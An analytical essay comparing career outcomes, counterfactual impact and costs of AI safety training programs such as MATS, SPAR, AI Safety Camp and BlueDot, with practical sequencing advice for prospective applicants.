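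The 24 people who answered Arb's survey were about 10% of all camp participants. Seventeen of them (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, so the 17 may include people who worked full-time in other fields. Eight respondents had already begun moving into AI safety before the camp and used the camp to help them do so.

The camp's 71% is close to MATS's 78%, but the two surveys don't show that the programs have similar results. MATS had no category for side projects, and its response rate was more than four times as high. If nobody else from the camps worked on safety, the 17 who did would be 7% of the 249 participants, compared with a minimum of 36% for MATS. Most of that difference comes from the response rates, so the 7% is no better an estimate than the 71%.

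In a funding appeal that Arb quotes, the camp's organisers listed 22 jobs and at least 13 founder's roles that alumni had held at AI safety organisations, as well as internships and other short posts. If each job or founder's role belonged to a different person, roughly 35 of the 249 participants (14%) had held one at some point.

That 14% could be too high, because some people probably held two of these positions, or too low, because the organisers won't have heard about every job. The list doesn't show who worked full-time or who still works in the field, and it mixes in-person and online camps. In a comment on Arb's report, Jan Kulveit argued that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one program.

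### Kairos's count and SPAR

Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported in 2026 that it had identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programs. It had an AI agent search for the current work of past participants in its records. Staff then checked each match by hand, including whether they considered the employer a mission-aligned organisation in AI safety or policy.

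This count uses the strictest definition of a job in the part-time evidence. It excludes a postdoc who thinks about alignment in the evenings, and probably most PhD students and independent researchers. Kairos calls the estimate conservative. An automated search can easily miss someone with a common name or no public profile, and Kairos hasn't published how many people it failed to trace.

Kairos's count of 80 isn't enough to calculate a rate for SPAR. It covers all of Kairos's programs, including Pathfinder, which supports the organisers of university AI safety groups. Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 had been SPAR mentees or how many participants it searched for.

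SPAR has supported more than 800 people, so even if all 80 had been mentees, they would be at most 10% of the total. A prospective mentee's chances could be higher than 10%, because Kairos probably missed some people, and many mentees joined recently or are still students who couldn't yet take a full-time job.

Kairos used to think that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, which is not quite the same as starting a job. It now estimates five to nine months. For SPAR, "most promising" might mean the top tenth of mentees. The others presumably take longer, so a count made within a year of a round would miss many of them.

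### BlueDot's 2022 course

The best before-and-after data on jobs comes from BlueDot Impact's 2022 course on AI alignment, in which participants read existing work and discussed it in groups but did no research project. BlueDot made offers to 342 of 450 applicants and estimated from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. It later checked participants' LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts, surveyed them in January 2024, and found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety.

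BlueDot gives the share later working full-time on AI safety as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%. Excluding the 18 people who started in the field, the conversion rate is between 32% and 38%. It is 32% (105 of 324) if all 18 stayed, and 38% (123 of 324) if they all left.

BlueDot used the full list of people offered places, so participants who lost interest early still count in the denominator. Limiting the figure to people who finished would probably have raised the percentage, but BlueDot couldn't do this because it had no reliable attendance records for 2022. It would also count someone who works on safety as outside the field if they left no trace online and didn't answer the survey.

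When they applied, 85 of the 105 already wanted to enter AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so, while the other 20 had shown no interest in a safety career. All 105 count as conversions because the definition depends on what people did before and after the course, not on why they changed.

### Which figures can be compared

The table gives each result as its source measured it. A dash marks a figure that the source doesn't publish.

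| Group | In safety work | Out of | Share | What counted | Delay | Response or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-time or mostly full-time** | | | | | | |
| MATS, first four programs | 56 | 72 | 78% | Employed, interning or independent alignment work | About 6 months to 2 years | 46% answered |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 11 | 18 | 61% | Full-time safety work | 3 or 5 months | 50% answered |
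| MATS, alumni from before 2026 | – | – | 75% | Alignment, transparency and security | Varies | – |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | – | 647 profiles | About 80% | Clay's own judgement | Varies | Half of alumni at most |
| **Part-time** | | | | | | |
| AI Safety Camps 4–6 | 21 | 101 | 21% | First AI or AI safety publication after camp | Varies | Looked up by Arb |
| AI Safety Camp, all camps | 17 | 24 | 71% | Safety work or side projects | Varies | About 10% answered |
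| All Kairos programs | About 80 | – | – | Full-time role at a core safety organisation | Varies | Automated search, checked by hand |
| **Course without research** | | | | | | |
| BlueDot, 2022 | 123 (18 at the start) | 342 | 36% | Roughly full-time safety work | About 2 years | Public profiles and a survey |

No row for a full-time program has the same definition, delay and coverage as a row for a part-time program. The two alumni surveys look the most alike, but they differ in what they counted and how many people answered. The 21% from Arb's search isn't comparable with any of the MATS rows, because it counts first publications and excludes people who had published before.

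Some comparisons within a format are safer. MATS's 75% and its earlier 80% probably use similar definitions and differ mainly in which alumni they include. The 61% from the extension and the 78% from the survey also come from the same program, but the 61% counts only full-time work and was measured much sooner after the fellows finished. Clay's 80% is close to MATS's own figures partly because many of the same people appear in both.

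BlueDot's 36% equals the minimum for the 2024 MATS survey, but BlueDot searched for everyone it had offered a place, whereas the MATS minimum is calculated as if everyone who didn't answer the survey had left the field. MATS alumni were therefore almost certainly more likely than BlueDot's to be working on safety. This is to be expected, since BlueDot made offers to three quarters of its applicants and MATS accepts only a small fraction.

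A larger share of MATS alumni than of AI Safety Camp or SPAR alumni probably work full-time on safety. Even if no one who ignored the 2024 survey had a safety job, 22% of MATS alumni were employed or interning, compared with about 14% for AI Safety Camp, from its organisers' list, and at most 10% for SPAR, from Kairos's count. The counts for the two part-time programs surely miss people, so the gap could be narrower than MATS's 75% suggests. None of these figures adjust for differences in who was admitted.

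Kairos could fill much of this gap without another survey because it has already checked its participant records against people's current jobs. For each SPAR round, it could publish how many mentees took part and how many later took safety jobs, leaving out anyone who had one beforehand. If MATS did the same for each cohort two years after the main program, when even the longest extensions would be over, readers could compare the two programs' rates.

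## How much of the outcome the program caused, and at what cost

Suppose two programs each admit 100 people and have no effect on anyone's career. One is famous and picks people with strong research records, 70 of whom would have gone into AI safety anyway. The other takes beginners, only 10 of whom would have. Two years later, the first program has a placement rate of 70% and the second has a rate of 10%, entirely because of a selection effect.

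Suppose that both programs do some good. The famous one raises the number of its participants who become researchers from 70 to 75, and the beginners' program raises its number from 10 to 20. The famous program still looks almost four times as successful, but it has produced five additional researchers and the beginners' program has produced ten. The famous program could never add more than 30, because the other 70 would have become researchers anyway.

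The career figures that programs publish are like the 75% and the 20% in this example. To calculate a program's effect from them, we would need to know how many of the same people would have entered the field without the program, and nobody can observe that directly.

A large share of MATS fellows would probably have entered AI safety research without the program. Even many of the applicants it rejects are very proficient, according to Ryan Kidd, who co-directs it. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they might have done in winter 2023–24 without MATS. Independent alignment research without a mentor was chosen by 24%, and the same work with a mentor by 13%. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% might have done such research anyway. Working at a tech company outside alignment was chosen by 21%. But these answers cover only one winter, and someone who spent it at a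 tech company could still have joined a safety team the following year.

### How many researchers AI Safety Camp added

Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp is the fullest public attempt to count additional researchers. Of the 101 online participants, 21 (20.8%) first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. On the most optimistic reading, the camp deserves credit for all 21.

Eight people, or 7.9%, remain after excluding those who had earlier research experience in AI or a related field and so were more likely to have published anyway. From this, Holton and Yagudin estimated with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants would become additional researchers if the camp continued in the same form.

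Removing people with research experience is a crude way to find out what the camp caused. This filter excludes a physicist who had published on machine learning but might never have thought of working on safety without the camp, and it keeps a beginner who had already decided on a safety career, even if the camp made no difference. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp draws on people who are already interested in AI safety. The sample is also small, so even with a perfect filter, eight out of 101 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

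Their survey gives a second estimate. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Elsewhere, the assessment lists five respondents who called the camp pivotal, which would raise that lower figure to 2%.

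Those five include Gavin Leech, whom Arb presents as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Leech was one of the two Arb directors who had attended it, and the camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment. However, Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and he wrote that the number surprised him.

Given all this, 5–10% is a reasonable guess, but 2–15% would be easier to defend. The estimate also treats all researchers as equal, so a person with one minor workshop paper counts as much as someone who leads a research team. Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research because they considered it too difficult.

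### What alumni and organisers believe

No comparable estimate seems to exist for MATS or SPAR, but people involved with both have said what they think the programs caused.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably", but MATS doesn't give separate figures for them. Among alumni who had got past a first round of job interviews, only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. But a program can contribute to a job offer without being the reason a person works in the field. A few alumni also reported drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, and another said the experience had slowed their involvement in AI safety. An accurate count of the researchers the program added would subtract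 anyone it put off.

Kairos believes its programs were the main reason for a large fraction of the roughly 80 moves into full-time safety jobs it has traced, though it admits that it is harder to be sure what caused the moves than that they happened. It notes that it works with people at an early stage, that many of them had been through no other organisation's programs, and that it surveys participants before and after. The surveys can show that someone's plans changed over three months, but not that they would have stayed the same without the program, because people who have just applied to a research program may already be changing their plans.

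Funders have also approached this question by asking people already in the field what influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes the funder's 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25%. Only six of 329 respondents (2%) named MATS, though it was then less than two years old and the answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. According to the essay, the sample came partly from organisations that do capacity-building work, and respondents knew which funder was running the survey, so the results should be read with caution.

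Several programs can also claim credit for the same person. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in the essay that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". AI Safety Camp's organisers count two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni. Both programs may have been necessary, and each could then truthfully say that Apollo depended on it, but a funder who added up the two claims would count Apollo twice.

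### Cost per additional researcher

Once we have an estimate of the share of participants who are additional, the cost follows from a simple division:

cost per additional researcher = cost per participant ÷ share of participants who are additional

Holton and Yagudin took the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants a year, which gives $600 to $3,000 per participant. The lower budget includes no stipends.

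| Yearly budget | Cost per participant | If 10% are additional | If 5% are additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $600 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The range of $6,000 to $60,000 depends heavily on the 5–10% figure. Counting all 21 people who first published after the camp would lower the cost to about $2,900 to $14,000, while using the survey's minimum of 1.6% would raise it to about $37,000 to $187,000.

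Full-time fellowships cost much more per person than part-time programs. If a hypothetical fellowship costs $30,000 per fellow and 10% of fellows become safety researchers only because of the program, each additional researcher costs $300,000. At 30% the cost is $100,000, and at 60% it is $50,000.

That $30,000 is close to what MATS used to cost. On a fundraising page from about 2024, MATS estimated that one fellow cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. It also said that donations had paid for 8.5 extra fellows in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each, and that further places in summer 2024 would cost $24,400 each. For summer 2025, Kidd quoted $35,000 per extra fellow. An extra place can cost less than the average because an organisation that already has an office and staff doesn't have to pay for them again. Arb's figures for AI Safety Camp are averages, so comparing them with the $22,400 would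 make MATS look too cheap.

At $35,000 per fellow, MATS would need 58% of its fellows to be additional, meaning they would not have entered the field otherwise, to match the most pessimistic of Arb's four estimates for the camp. If 70% would have entered anyway, as in the made-up example, MATS would cost at least about $117,000 per additional researcher. That could still be less than the camp's cost if the camp's true rate is near 1.6% and its budget is near $300,000, because MATS would then match the camp with 19% of its fellows additional.

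The $35,000 figure is out of date, however. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, a total of $27,000 before housing, meals, travel and staff. For winter 2027, the stipend is $19,200, and fellows in technical tracks can use up to $16,000 a month for computing. A technical fellow who used the whole allowance for three months would cost $67,200 before housing, though many will presumably use less.

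MATS offered fellows in its autumn 2026 round extensions of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. If three quarters of fellows take an extension, the stipends alone add about $35,000 to $69,000 per fellow admitted. A funder who judges MATS by where its alumni work after the extension should include the extension's cost.

Some fellowships cost less. Pivotal Research's largest cash payment to a fellow in summer 2026 was £10,000, which included help with housing but not the cost of travel, meals, desks and staff. SPAR's cost per mentee should be far lower, but Kairos doesn't publish a figure, and its $50 million grant covers too many other programs to be used to estimate one.

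### Better researchers, sooner

Kidd replied to Holton and Yagudin that MATS puts more emphasis on speeding people up than on converting them. This is also an objection to this way of working out costs, because counting additional researchers leaves out the benefit of helping people become competent sooner.

Getting researchers started sooner matters, and its value can be roughly estimated. In the discussion of Arb's assessment, Joel Becker pointed out that a cost-effectiveness model from the Center for AI Safety discounts future research by 20% a year, because work done sooner may be worth more. At that rate, ten years of work by one additional researcher are worth about 4.5 years of work done now. A program that gets four or five people started a year early therefore does about as much good as one that adds a single researcher for ten years.

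Suppose that 100 fellows cost $35,000 each, that 10 of them are additional and stay for ten years, and that another 60 start a year earlier than they would have. The fellowship then pays about $33,000 a year for the equivalent of 105 years of research. Arb estimates that 100 camp participants include 5 to 10 additional researchers. If they also stay for ten years, the camp pays between $1,300 and $13,300 for each discounted year. Counting the earlier starts greatly improves the fellowship's result, but its researchers would still have to produce 2.5 to 25 times as much value per year as the camp's to make up the difference in cost.

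Becker noted that in the same model, a research engineer counts for a tenth of a research scientist, so a judgement about quality can change the result as much as any item in the budget. Kidd guessed that the median MATS fellow has slightly more research impact than the median person who received a grant in 2022 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports individual researchers. Nobody has made the same comparison for AI Safety Camp. A funder who thinks a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work will care much less about the number of additional researchers than one who thinks the field needs many competent people.

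The evidence for the head start is weaker than the argument for it. In the 2024 alumni survey, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Some of the others may have answered that they would not have published at all without MATS. The question was also about papers and posts, whereas Kidd's claim is about how quickly people become good researchers, which is harder for respondents to judge.

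Kidd also thinks that the shortage of mentors limits the field more than the shortage of money does. If so, the mentor time a program uses matters more than the money it spends, and none of these budgets include that time.

### Mentors' time and participants' time

SPAR mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week for 13 weeks. With about four mentees per project, that is roughly 7 to 33 hours per mentee. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, this time is worth about $670 to $3,300 per mentee, which is as much as AI Safety Camp's entire cost per participant. A MATS mentor who spends the median two hours a week with a fellow gives 24 hours over 12 weeks, worth $2,400 at the same rate. That adds little to $35,000, though some MATS mentors' time is probably worth far more than $100 an hour to the field.

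AI Safety Camp uses less of this scarce time. Linda Linsefors, one of its organisers, explained in the same discussion that the camp sets a lower bar for research leads than MATS does for mentors, so it can find many more of them. Some leads are learning on the job, which may make the camp's research worse, but most are not people MATS would otherwise have recruited.

The budgets of part-time programs leave out participants' unpaid hours, which are also a cost to society. A camp participant has traditionally worked about 100 hours. At the $30 an hour that MATS paid its fellows in winter 2023–24, those hours are worth $3,000, more than most versions of the camp spend on each person. Including them would raise Arb's range from $6,000–60,000 to $36,000–120,000 per additional researcher. This may overstate the cost, since the hours often replace leisure, and people who enjoy the work or learn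 from it get something in return.

Full-time fellows lose wages instead. Someone who leaves a job that pays $150,000 a year gives up about $34,600 over 12 weeks. The current MATS stipend replaces $19,200 of this, leaving a loss of about $15,400. Kidd wrote that many MATS fellows had, or could have had, highly paid jobs in industry and accepted $30 to $50 an hour. A student with a free summer may lose no wages.

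Rejected applicants also spend time applying. If each of the 2,077 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 and got no offer spent three hours on the application, together they spent about 49 hours for every offer MATS made.

### What happened to doctors who were almost selected

Comparing a program's participants with similar applicants who didn't take part would give a better estimate of what the program causes. Thomas-Walters found no such published comparison for AI safety programs, but medicine has a good one. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studied young doctors who applied between 1965 and 1975 to a training program at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Those who got in spent two or three years doing research under the agency's scientists.

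The study was unusually informative because of its timing. Joining the program satisfied a doctor's military obligation during the Vietnam War, so many doctors with little interest in research applied. Applicants who passed a screen based on documents were invited to interviews. Long afterwards, an archivist found index cards for applicants who had reached the interviews but not been chosen. The researchers could therefore compare 1,929 men who attended with 1,146 who had passed the same screen but did not attend, and follow both groups through almost their whole careers.

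The two groups still differed at the start, with attendees more likely to have published, to hold a PhD and to come from a leading medical school. Azoulay and colleagues used these and other characteristics to estimate each applicant's probability of attending. They gave more weight to applicants whose result was unlikely given that estimate, such as a doctor with a strong record who didn't get in. After this weighting, the two groups looked alike on every characteristic the researchers had measured.

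| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points |
| Publications after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | 64% more |
| Joined the research elite, by prizes and similar honours | 7.7% | 2.2% | 1.77 times the odds |

The adjustment removed about a quarter of the raw 23-point gap in research jobs. Attendees had published more than twice as much as the unsuccessful applicants, but the program's estimated effect on publications was a 64% increase. Across the measures of research output, the adjustment reduced the estimates by 25% to 50%. The remaining effects were still large for a program of two or three years, especially since many of those applicants got research training elsewhere.

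The weighting can't correct for things the researchers didn't measure. If interviewers recognised ambition or talent that didn't show up on paper, some of the remaining effect is also due to selection. Attendees had applied to more of the agency's institutes on average (3.9, compared with 2.9), which may mean they wanted a research career more. But the interviewers' choices seem to have been partly arbitrary, which makes the comparison more credible. Harold Varmus, who later directed the agency, thought he owed his place largely to his studies in literature, because his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. The researchers considered using the draft lottery, which would have been close to a true experiment, but a doctor's lottery number did not predict whether he attended.

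The study shows that an intensive research program can change careers, and that a fair comparison can remove a large part of the apparent effect. It doesn't show how much of MATS's placement rate would have occurred without the program. People who apply to MATS mostly want to work on AI safety already, whereas many of the doctors wanted to avoid the war, so MATS's unsuccessful applicants may be more likely than the rejected doctors to enter their field by another route. The study also doesn't compare full-time with part-time training, because nobody in it did the same research training for ten hours a week.

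### Designs that could isolate the format

MATS could run a similar study. For summer 2026, it made 126 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list, according to MATS's review of its selection. If none of those 63 got in later, MATS could check in two years how many people in each group worked on safety. If about half of each group ended up in the field, one round would be too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 22 percentage points. Five rounds of the same size would lower that threshold to about 10 percentage points.

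A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, because those admitted and those rejected would differ only by chance. It probably wouldn't lower the quality of MATS's cohorts much, since the program's application data predict mentors' ratings so poorly.

Both designs would measure the effect of MATS as a whole, including its mentors, stipend, office and reputation. To isolate the effect of the schedule, a program would have to assign weekly hours at random and keep everything else the same. It could offer the same mentors and hourly pay to two remote groups, one working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and the other 10 hours a week for 48 weeks. Each person would work 480 hours, so a difference in outcomes would come from how the hours were spread. If both groups instead worked for 12 weeks, the experiment would show the combined effect of the extra hours and the fuller week, which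 is closer to the choice that applicants face now. In either case, researchers should count time from the day of admission, or the group that finished earlier would have longer to find jobs.

Such an experiment could include only people able to accept either schedule. It would exclude engineers who can't quit their jobs and parents who are free only in the evenings, so the results might not apply to the people who most need part-time programs.

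SPAR could run an easier study if Kairos goes ahead with paying mentees, by offering stipends to a random half at first. If each half had 250 mentees and 10% of those without stipends later moved into safety jobs, the study could reliably detect a rise to about 19% among those offered stipends. But it would measure the stipend's whole effect, not only the effect of the extra hours it let people work.

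The programs' existing records are less useful for this purpose. Comparing AI Safety Camp alumni from before and after it moved from in-person camps to online ones could show whether careers changed noticeably, but the participants changed as well. Holton thought that the early camps attracted people who were more committed, because AI safety was more obscure then, and who lived in particular places. Early alumni have also had more years to find jobs, and the pandemic disrupted everyone's plans at the time of the move. Arb based its main estimate on the online camps alone partly for these reasons. Leech believes that the encouragement he got from the camp works far better in person, but a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't test that, and it would be more informative about location than about weekly hours.

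SPAR's range of weekly hours allows a more promising comparison because everyone joins the same remote program. To rule out differences between mentors and topics, SPAR could compare mentees on the same project who worked 5 and 20 hours a week, adjusting for their experience, employment and career plans when they applied. If the 20-hour mentees did no better, that would be decent evidence that extra hours matter little within that range. If they did much better, it would be hard to say why, because mentees choose their own hours.

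MATS should have similar records for full-time work, since it pays fellows who work fewer than 40 hours a week in proportion to their participation. But it allows reduced hours so rarely that there may be too few half-time fellows to compare.

All of these studies require organisers to keep track of people they turned down, which is harder than following alumni. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants, and hopes it can also track the impact of programs. If rejected applicants agree to be in it, several programs could follow them without running separate surveys. However, people can opt out at any time, and those who have given up on AI safety have the least reason to stay.

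## Part-time programs as a step towards full-time fellowships

Without such studies, newcomers mostly rely on advice about which programs to join and in what order. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* starts with two short courses from BlueDot and continues with ARENA, a month-long technical bootcamp whose material people can also work through online. One or more part-time projects follow, then a full-time fellowship, and finally a job. By the guide's estimate, the whole process takes several months if all goes well, and a year or more for the median person.

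On its page for prospective applicants, MATS suggests part-time research programs like SPAR as one way to prepare, along with self-directed research or a master's or PhD in AI safety with a strong supervisor. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes that fellowships send people who need more skill to a "lower tier fellowship or course".

### What each step should add

An introductory course teaches newcomers which risks researchers worry about and why. This may help them get into MATS, which asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank AI risks and scored their answers against a reference list. A short course could teach someone the expected order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors wanted to work with 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth, though high scorers may also have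 had stronger applications in other ways.

Technical training mainly prepares people for the part-time project. Many mentors assume participants know ARENA's material, and SPAR tells technical applicants to complete it and try replicating published papers.

The main aim of the part-time project is a first strong result, preferably a paper at a leading conference. The *Roadmap* gives such results much more weight than the name of a program on a résumé. It warns that people will probably need several part-time projects in a row to get a strong result. This is realistic, because a typical team has about half the hours a conference paper takes. First authors also get more credit than their coauthors, and a team of four usually has only one first author. A mentee who needs a paper for a fellowship application should ask about authorship before accepting a place.

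A good reference may be easier to get than a paper, and MATS mentors favour applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants with such a referee, compared with 11.3% of those with a referee in academic AI research. References added only modestly to the information in the rest of an application.

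Employers seem to care about references even more. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. This counted for more than publications or interviews, and general praise from professors counted for little. Whether employers know the mentor could therefore matter a lot for a SPAR mentee.

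A part-time project also lets people test their interest in research before they give up a job for it, but it is a weaker test of ability. Some organisations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision, and a part-time participant may work a quarter of those hours.

A full-time fellowship adds to the benefits of a part-time program. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Some fellowships also lead directly to a job with the organisation that runs them. Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety.

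A good assessment from one program may not help a person get into the next. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships exchange letters of recommendation to spend less time reviewing candidates a similar program has already assessed. Its author suspects that only the big full-time programs could make this normal.

Simply having taken part in AI safety activities also seems to help applicants very little. MATS counted how many kinds of activity, such as courses or research programs, each applicant had ticked on its form. When one applicant whom mentors ranked is paired at random with one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant has the higher count 52.5% of the time (splitting ties evenly), compared with 50% by chance. This is a crude test of part-time research, because someone who did three SPAR projects ticks the same box as someone who did one badly. A fault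 in the form also made many applicants' lists of specific programs unreliable, so the analysis doesn't show how SPAR alumni did. Still, a mentee who leaves SPAR without a result or a good reference probably won't get into MATS just for having taken part.

### How many fellows came this way

Few full-time fellows list an earlier program on LinkedIn, although most would have done one if the recommended sequence were usually followed. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 80 of 647 people from nine fellowships (12.4%) listed an earlier AI safety fellowship. The share was slightly higher for MATS, at 33 of 218 (15.1%).

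The profiles show 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. According to MATS, a physicist named Naci took part in both MATS and SPAR, studying AI hardware and its supply chains with a different mentor in each. But the counts include moves in both directions, so some people may have done MATS first. Even if all 22 links belonged to different people who did the part-time program first, those people would make up only 10% of the MATS profiles.

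The true share is probably higher. Clay thinks people are much less likely to mention less competitive programs on LinkedIn, and someone who can list MATS has little reason to add three months of unpaid evening work. SPAR was also far smaller when many of these fellows started out, so fewer could have joined.

These gaps would have to be very large for most MATS fellows to have taken the recommended route. If all 33 alumni who list an earlier fellowship did a part-time one, and two thirds of the alumni who did one left it off their profiles, the real number would be 99, or 45%. To reach half, about 70% would have to have left it off, and more if some of the 33 did a full-time fellowship such as ERA. Most MATS fellows in this dataset probably arrived by another route, and Clay also concludes that fellowships mostly take people from outside the standard sequence.

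The sequence could still be good advice for the people it is meant for. Someone who gets into MATS without a part-time program may have a PhD or years of experience in machine learning, and a newcomer with neither can't take the same route.

### Other routes

Some people go from a part-time project straight to a job, for example when a SPAR mentor hires a former mentee. Since employers so strongly prefer people they have worked with, a mentee whose mentor is recruiting may have a better chance of being hired by that mentor than by anyone else. Some of the roughly 80 people Kairos traced to full-time safety jobs may have taken this route, but Kairos doesn't say how many did another fellowship in between.

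Others stay part-time for longer before they apply for anything full-time. Two three-month projects at 10 hours a week add up to about 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. People who start a second project with a new mentor gain another reference, while those who stay with their first team get more time to work on a paper that is already under way. AI Safety Camp has advised participants not to commit to anything beyond the program's official end, but it encourages teams that work well together to continue.

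People can also start with a full-time fellowship. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by someone who gave up a place on a master's program to join MATS in autumn 2026, with no machine learning or AI safety experience on their résumé. They did have research experience, with one paper on automated planning and two in mathematics, and were working as a software engineering intern at a large technology company. Eight of the nine groups of mentors they applied to at MATS still turned them down. Mentors from OpenAI's safety team accepted them, although OpenAI had earlier rejected them for its own fellowship.

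A full-time fellowship can itself be an early step. In Clay's data, 17 of 84 ERA fellows (20.2%) did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 6.9% of MATS fellows.

Some people may never want to work on safety full-time. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* thinks most people can find four to eight hours a week alongside a job, and suggests treating this as a separate decision from whether to leave the job. Six hours a week for 48 weeks is 288 hours a year, or about seven full-time weeks. That is enough to maintain a useful dataset or help with other people's experiments, and the person keeps their salary and could donate some of it. Part-time work is a poor fit for research where being a few months late means someone else publishes first.

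### How quickly people move

Kairos's most promising participants now take about five to nine months to have an impact, down from one to three years. Kairos thinks the main reason is a stronger sense of urgency. More people now drop out of university to do safety work, or leave well-paid jobs to retrain quickly.

For SPAR, the estimate covers only about the top tenth of participants, or 50 people in a round of 500. Kairos doesn't define "impact" or say when it starts counting. If its staff judge who is promising partly by who moves fastest, the estimate will be too short for people who looked promising at the start.

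Five to nine months is hardly enough for the recommended sequence. A SPAR project takes three months. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS program opened on August 18, and the program starts on January 19 and lasts nearly three months. Someone who finished SPAR just as applications opened would need about 11 months to complete both programs before looking for a job. The fastest people probably apply to fellowships while still at SPAR or skip fellowships, unless Kairos counts the work they do as fellows.

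### An engineer with a family

A software engineer with two children, no published papers and 10 free hours a week could finish BlueDot's technical course in six weeks, at five hours a week. ARENA's bootcamp would use up a month of leave, so the engineer would probably study the material at home. If that takes 160 hours, it would add 16 weeks, though an experienced programmer could skip some of the material. A SPAR project would then take 13 weeks. The total would be 35 weeks, or about eight months, plus any wait for the next round.

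At SPAR, the engineer should apply to several projects that need strong programming skills, ideally ones with mentors at safety organisations. If the project goes well but the paper isn't finished, another few months with the same team would probably be more useful than starting a new topic.

Applying to a full-time fellowship is a lot of work for someone with a job. The applicant who wrote about MATS spent 35 to 40 hours on the application, including about 25 to 30 on the second stage's tests and essays, which applicants had about a week to complete. The engineer would need to take several days off.

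The stipend might be enough to live on. MATS pays $1,600 a week, equivalent to $83,200 a year, and provides housing, though that housing may not be enough for a family. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in 2026, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, and let fellows work from home. But Anthropic's fellowship lasts only four months unless it is extended, and it doesn't guarantee a job. The engineer should therefore keep the current job until an offer arrives, and apply for safety jobs at the same time as fellowships.

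### A doctoral student with a free summer

Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning has two first-author papers and is free from June to August. The *Roadmap* advises published machine learning researchers to apply only to top fellowships or directly for jobs. The next MATS summer program fits the student's free months, and applications open on December 17. A part-time project in the spring would probably finish too late to improve that application.

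The student's papers don't show any knowledge of AI safety, so a week-long BlueDot course would be worth taking before applying. The student should then choose mentors whose research is close to those papers, because MATS gives less weight to experience from distant fields. Anthropic's fellowship would be harder to fit in because it lasts four months, over a month longer than the MATS summer program.

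If MATS rejects the student, they could do a SPAR project or write a safety paper with their supervisor, then reapply. MATS says it routinely accepts people after many applications. If MATS accepts the student, the harder decision may be whether to extend in August, because an extension of 6 to 12 months would probably mean taking leave from the doctorate.

The table shows how a different fact could change each person's choice.

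| If this were true | Better choice |
|---|---|
| **Engineer** | |
| A partner's income or savings could support the family for a year | Apply to full-time fellowships now, while also looking for a part-time project |
| The employer offered four months of unpaid leave | Take a full-time fellowship if one comes up, even with no job to follow |
| A transition grant from Coefficient Giving or BlueDot covered living costs | Do the technical training full-time |
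| The engineer had no right to work in the US, UK or Canada | Rule out Anthropic's fellowship; consider SPAR, or MATS in Berkeley on a J-1 visa |
| **Doctoral student** | |
| The papers were in a field with little programming | Start with ARENA and a part-time project |
| The supervisor needed the student all summer | Do a part-time project alongside the doctorate |
| The doctorate was nearly finished | Apply for safety jobs as well as fellowships |

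Both people should probably apply for a full-time fellowship earlier than the sequence suggests. The first stage took the MATS applicant about two hours, and MATS says an earlier rejection doesn't count against anyone. The engineer should decide with their family beforehand how to respond to an offer, because the MATS applicant had only a few days to accept.
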